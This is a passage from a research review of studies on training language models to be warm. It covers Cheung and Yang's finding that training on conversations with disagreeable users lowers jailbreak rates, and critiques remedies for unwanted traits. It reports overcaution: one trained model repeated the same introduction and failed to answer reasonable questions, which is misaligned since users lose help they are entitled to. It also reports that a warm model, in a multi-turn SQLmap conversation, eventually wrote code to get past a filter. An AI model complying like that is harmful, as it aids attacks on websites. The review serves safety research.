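Cheung and Yang tried to change those associations by choosing which conversations to train on. They were concerned that training a model to be empathetic makes it easier to jailbreak, or talk into complying with a harmful request. They argue that the assistant is both warm and compliant in ordinary empathetic conversations because nothing forces it to hold a limit while staying warm. A blunt, sceptical user pushes the assistant to do both.

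They chose this kind of user after a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B. They divided a set of dialogues into ten groups by whether the user was high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits, trained a model on each group, and tested how often jailbreaks succeeded. Jailbreaks succeeded least often on the model trained on dialogues with users low in agreeableness. The pilot used the same jailbreak test as the main experiments, so the results on the three models that weren't in the pilot are better evidence.

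The first experiment used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,431 examples from each of several sources. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a standard collection, made three of the four easier to jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate rose from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3-3B. Training on the dialogues with disagreeable users lowered the rate in all four models, though by only 2 to 4 percentage points in Qwen and SmolLM3. These collections differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's personality.

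The second experiment was better controlled because every version began with the same ShareGPT conversations. One version used the Oxford instructions to make the assistant warmer. Another made only the users less agreeable. The full method paired disagreeable users with an assistant that stayed warm and calmed the situation. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Original | Warm assistant | Disagreeable user | Both |
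|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 36% | 32% | 27% |

Warm training made two models easier to jailbreak and two harder, so it didn't weaken safety consistently. The full method gave a lower jailbreak rate than warm training in all four, but only the difference in Llama is statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. Cheung and Yang's figures don't support their claim that the method improved both safety measures in all four models. After the full method, SmolLM3 and Qwen were still slightly easier to jailbreak than the original models. On the other measure, a set of red-teaming prompts, Qwen gave harmful responses 38% of the time after the full method and 32% after warm training.

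Changing only the users gave the lowest jailbreak rate in three models, but it left Qwen and Mistral colder than their originals on the Oxford warmth measure. The full method made all four models warmer than their originals, though Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from ordinary warm training. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

In the third experiment, which used mental-health conversations, the full method beat warm training on both measures in every model. SmolLM3's jailbreak rate was 8% with the full method and 25% with warm training. Qwen's was 66% with the full method and 74% with warm training, but it was 51% before training. The same untrained Qwen had scored 40% in the other two experiments, which raises a question about the measurements.

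Cheung and Yang conclude that safety can come from the pattern of conversation alone, without examples that teach refusal. But when they had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies, they instructed it to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing, which weakens this claim. The version that changed only the users' messages had no such instructions and also did well, so it is better evidence for the claim. But they didn't train a version on the unaltered conversations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement any training on ShareGPT would have produced.

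The test also counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase and as a successful jailbreak if it didn't, so it barely measured how useful the replies were. In a separate five-message conversation about SQLmap, a program for finding security holes in websites, the warm model eventually wrote code to get past a filter. The model trained with the full method answered every message with much the same introduction to the program. It never gave harmful code, but it also failed to answer reasonable questions.

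#### The angle between warmth and compliance

Cheung and Yang also looked for an explanation inside the models. They computed one direction for warmth and another for compliance with harmful requests, then averaged the absolute value of the cosine between them over the middle layers. If the two directions overlap, making a model warmer should also make it more compliant.

| Model | Original | Warm assistant | Both |
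|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

The full method gave a slightly smaller cosine between the warmth and compliance directions than warm training did in three models. Cheung and Yang call this result exploratory, which may still overstate its value. The directions were almost at right angles after either kind of training, so moving Llama 10 units toward warmth would move it 0.29 units toward compliance after one and 0.26 after the other. That difference can hardly explain jailbreak rates of 56% and 28%. Ordinary warm training also reduced the cosine in every model, including the two that became easier to jailbreak. The compliance direction came from requests that Llama had answered or refused, including only 54 refusals, so it may not suit the other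 three models.

#### Why the Oxford models kept refusing

These results seem to conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models refused about as many harmful requests as the originals. The training data may explain the difference, since Ibrahim's team included some of ChatGPT's refusals, while Cheung and Yang say their source data contained no explicit refusals. Cheung and Yang also used smaller models on average and trained them for five epochs, whereas Ibrahim's team mainly tested theirs after two. Cheung and Yang's tests included prompts designed to get around refusals, while Ibrahim's team used the plainer requests in AdvBench.

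The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because warm training lowered the jailbreak rate in half of Cheung and Yang's models. Together, the two studies suggest that warmth doesn't necessarily weaken refusals, but that a developer should keep some refusals in the training data. Training on the same warm conversations with and without refusals would test this.

### Remedies for wanted traits

Researchers developed most of these methods for data with an obvious fault, such as insecure code or false answers. But when a developer trains a model to be warmer or more playful, the data look fine, and the method must not remove the trait the data are meant to teach.

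| Remedy | What the training was meant to teach | What the developer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | New facts | A vector for the unwanted trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Arithmetic, coding, capital letters | An instruction that brings out the trait |
| Stratified inoculation | Styles and habits, such as giving historical context | The instruction, and examples without the trait |
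| Low-agreeableness conditioning | Warmth | A test for the trait, to choose the conversations |

The two 2026 studies in the lower rows come closest to closing the gap. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured whether a wanted trait survived, but the traits in most of their pairs have no natural connection. For example, nothing about French leads to capital letters, so the model only had to separate two habits that the researchers had combined. Cheung and Yang trained a trait that developers want, but they tested for jailbreaks and didn't measure whether their models agreed with users' mistakes.

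Naturally related traits may be harder to separate. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point to an experiment in which Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness and found that it also learned less empathy. An instruction to be playful probably makes empathetic replies less surprising too, so the model learns less empathy from them. Inoculating warm data with an instruction to agree with everything the user says could likewise make the model learn less warmth.

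Inoculation would be worth trying on the Oxford data. The experiment with odd tastes in art suggests that it can prevent a trait that the training answers don't show, and the Oxford team's measures of warmth and of agreement with false beliefs would reveal its effect on both the wanted trait and the unwanted one. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

### Naming the trait in advance

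Almost all of these methods require the developer to know which trait to worry about. Persona vectors and inoculation both require a prompt that describes the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note this limitation in their own detector, which measured eight traits they had chosen beforehand and could not flag a dataset that fails in some other way. The training data for low-agreeableness conditioning doesn't mention jailbreaks, but Cheung and Yang selected the method by testing for jailbreaks.

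Traits that nobody anticipated are therefore the hardest to prevent. OpenAI, for example, would have had no reason to inoculate the Nerdy personality against goblins. Broad descriptions help to some extent, as the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt did with three datasets. They work when the unwanted traits belong to a recognisable bad character, but a liking for goblins or for early rewards doesn't belong to one.

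A developer can limit some changes without specifying them. Zhao and colleagues did this by penalizing changes in how a model responds without a system prompt. But this works only when the wanted trait should be confined to one prompt. If a developer wants a model to be warm under every prompt, penalizing every change would also block the warmth.
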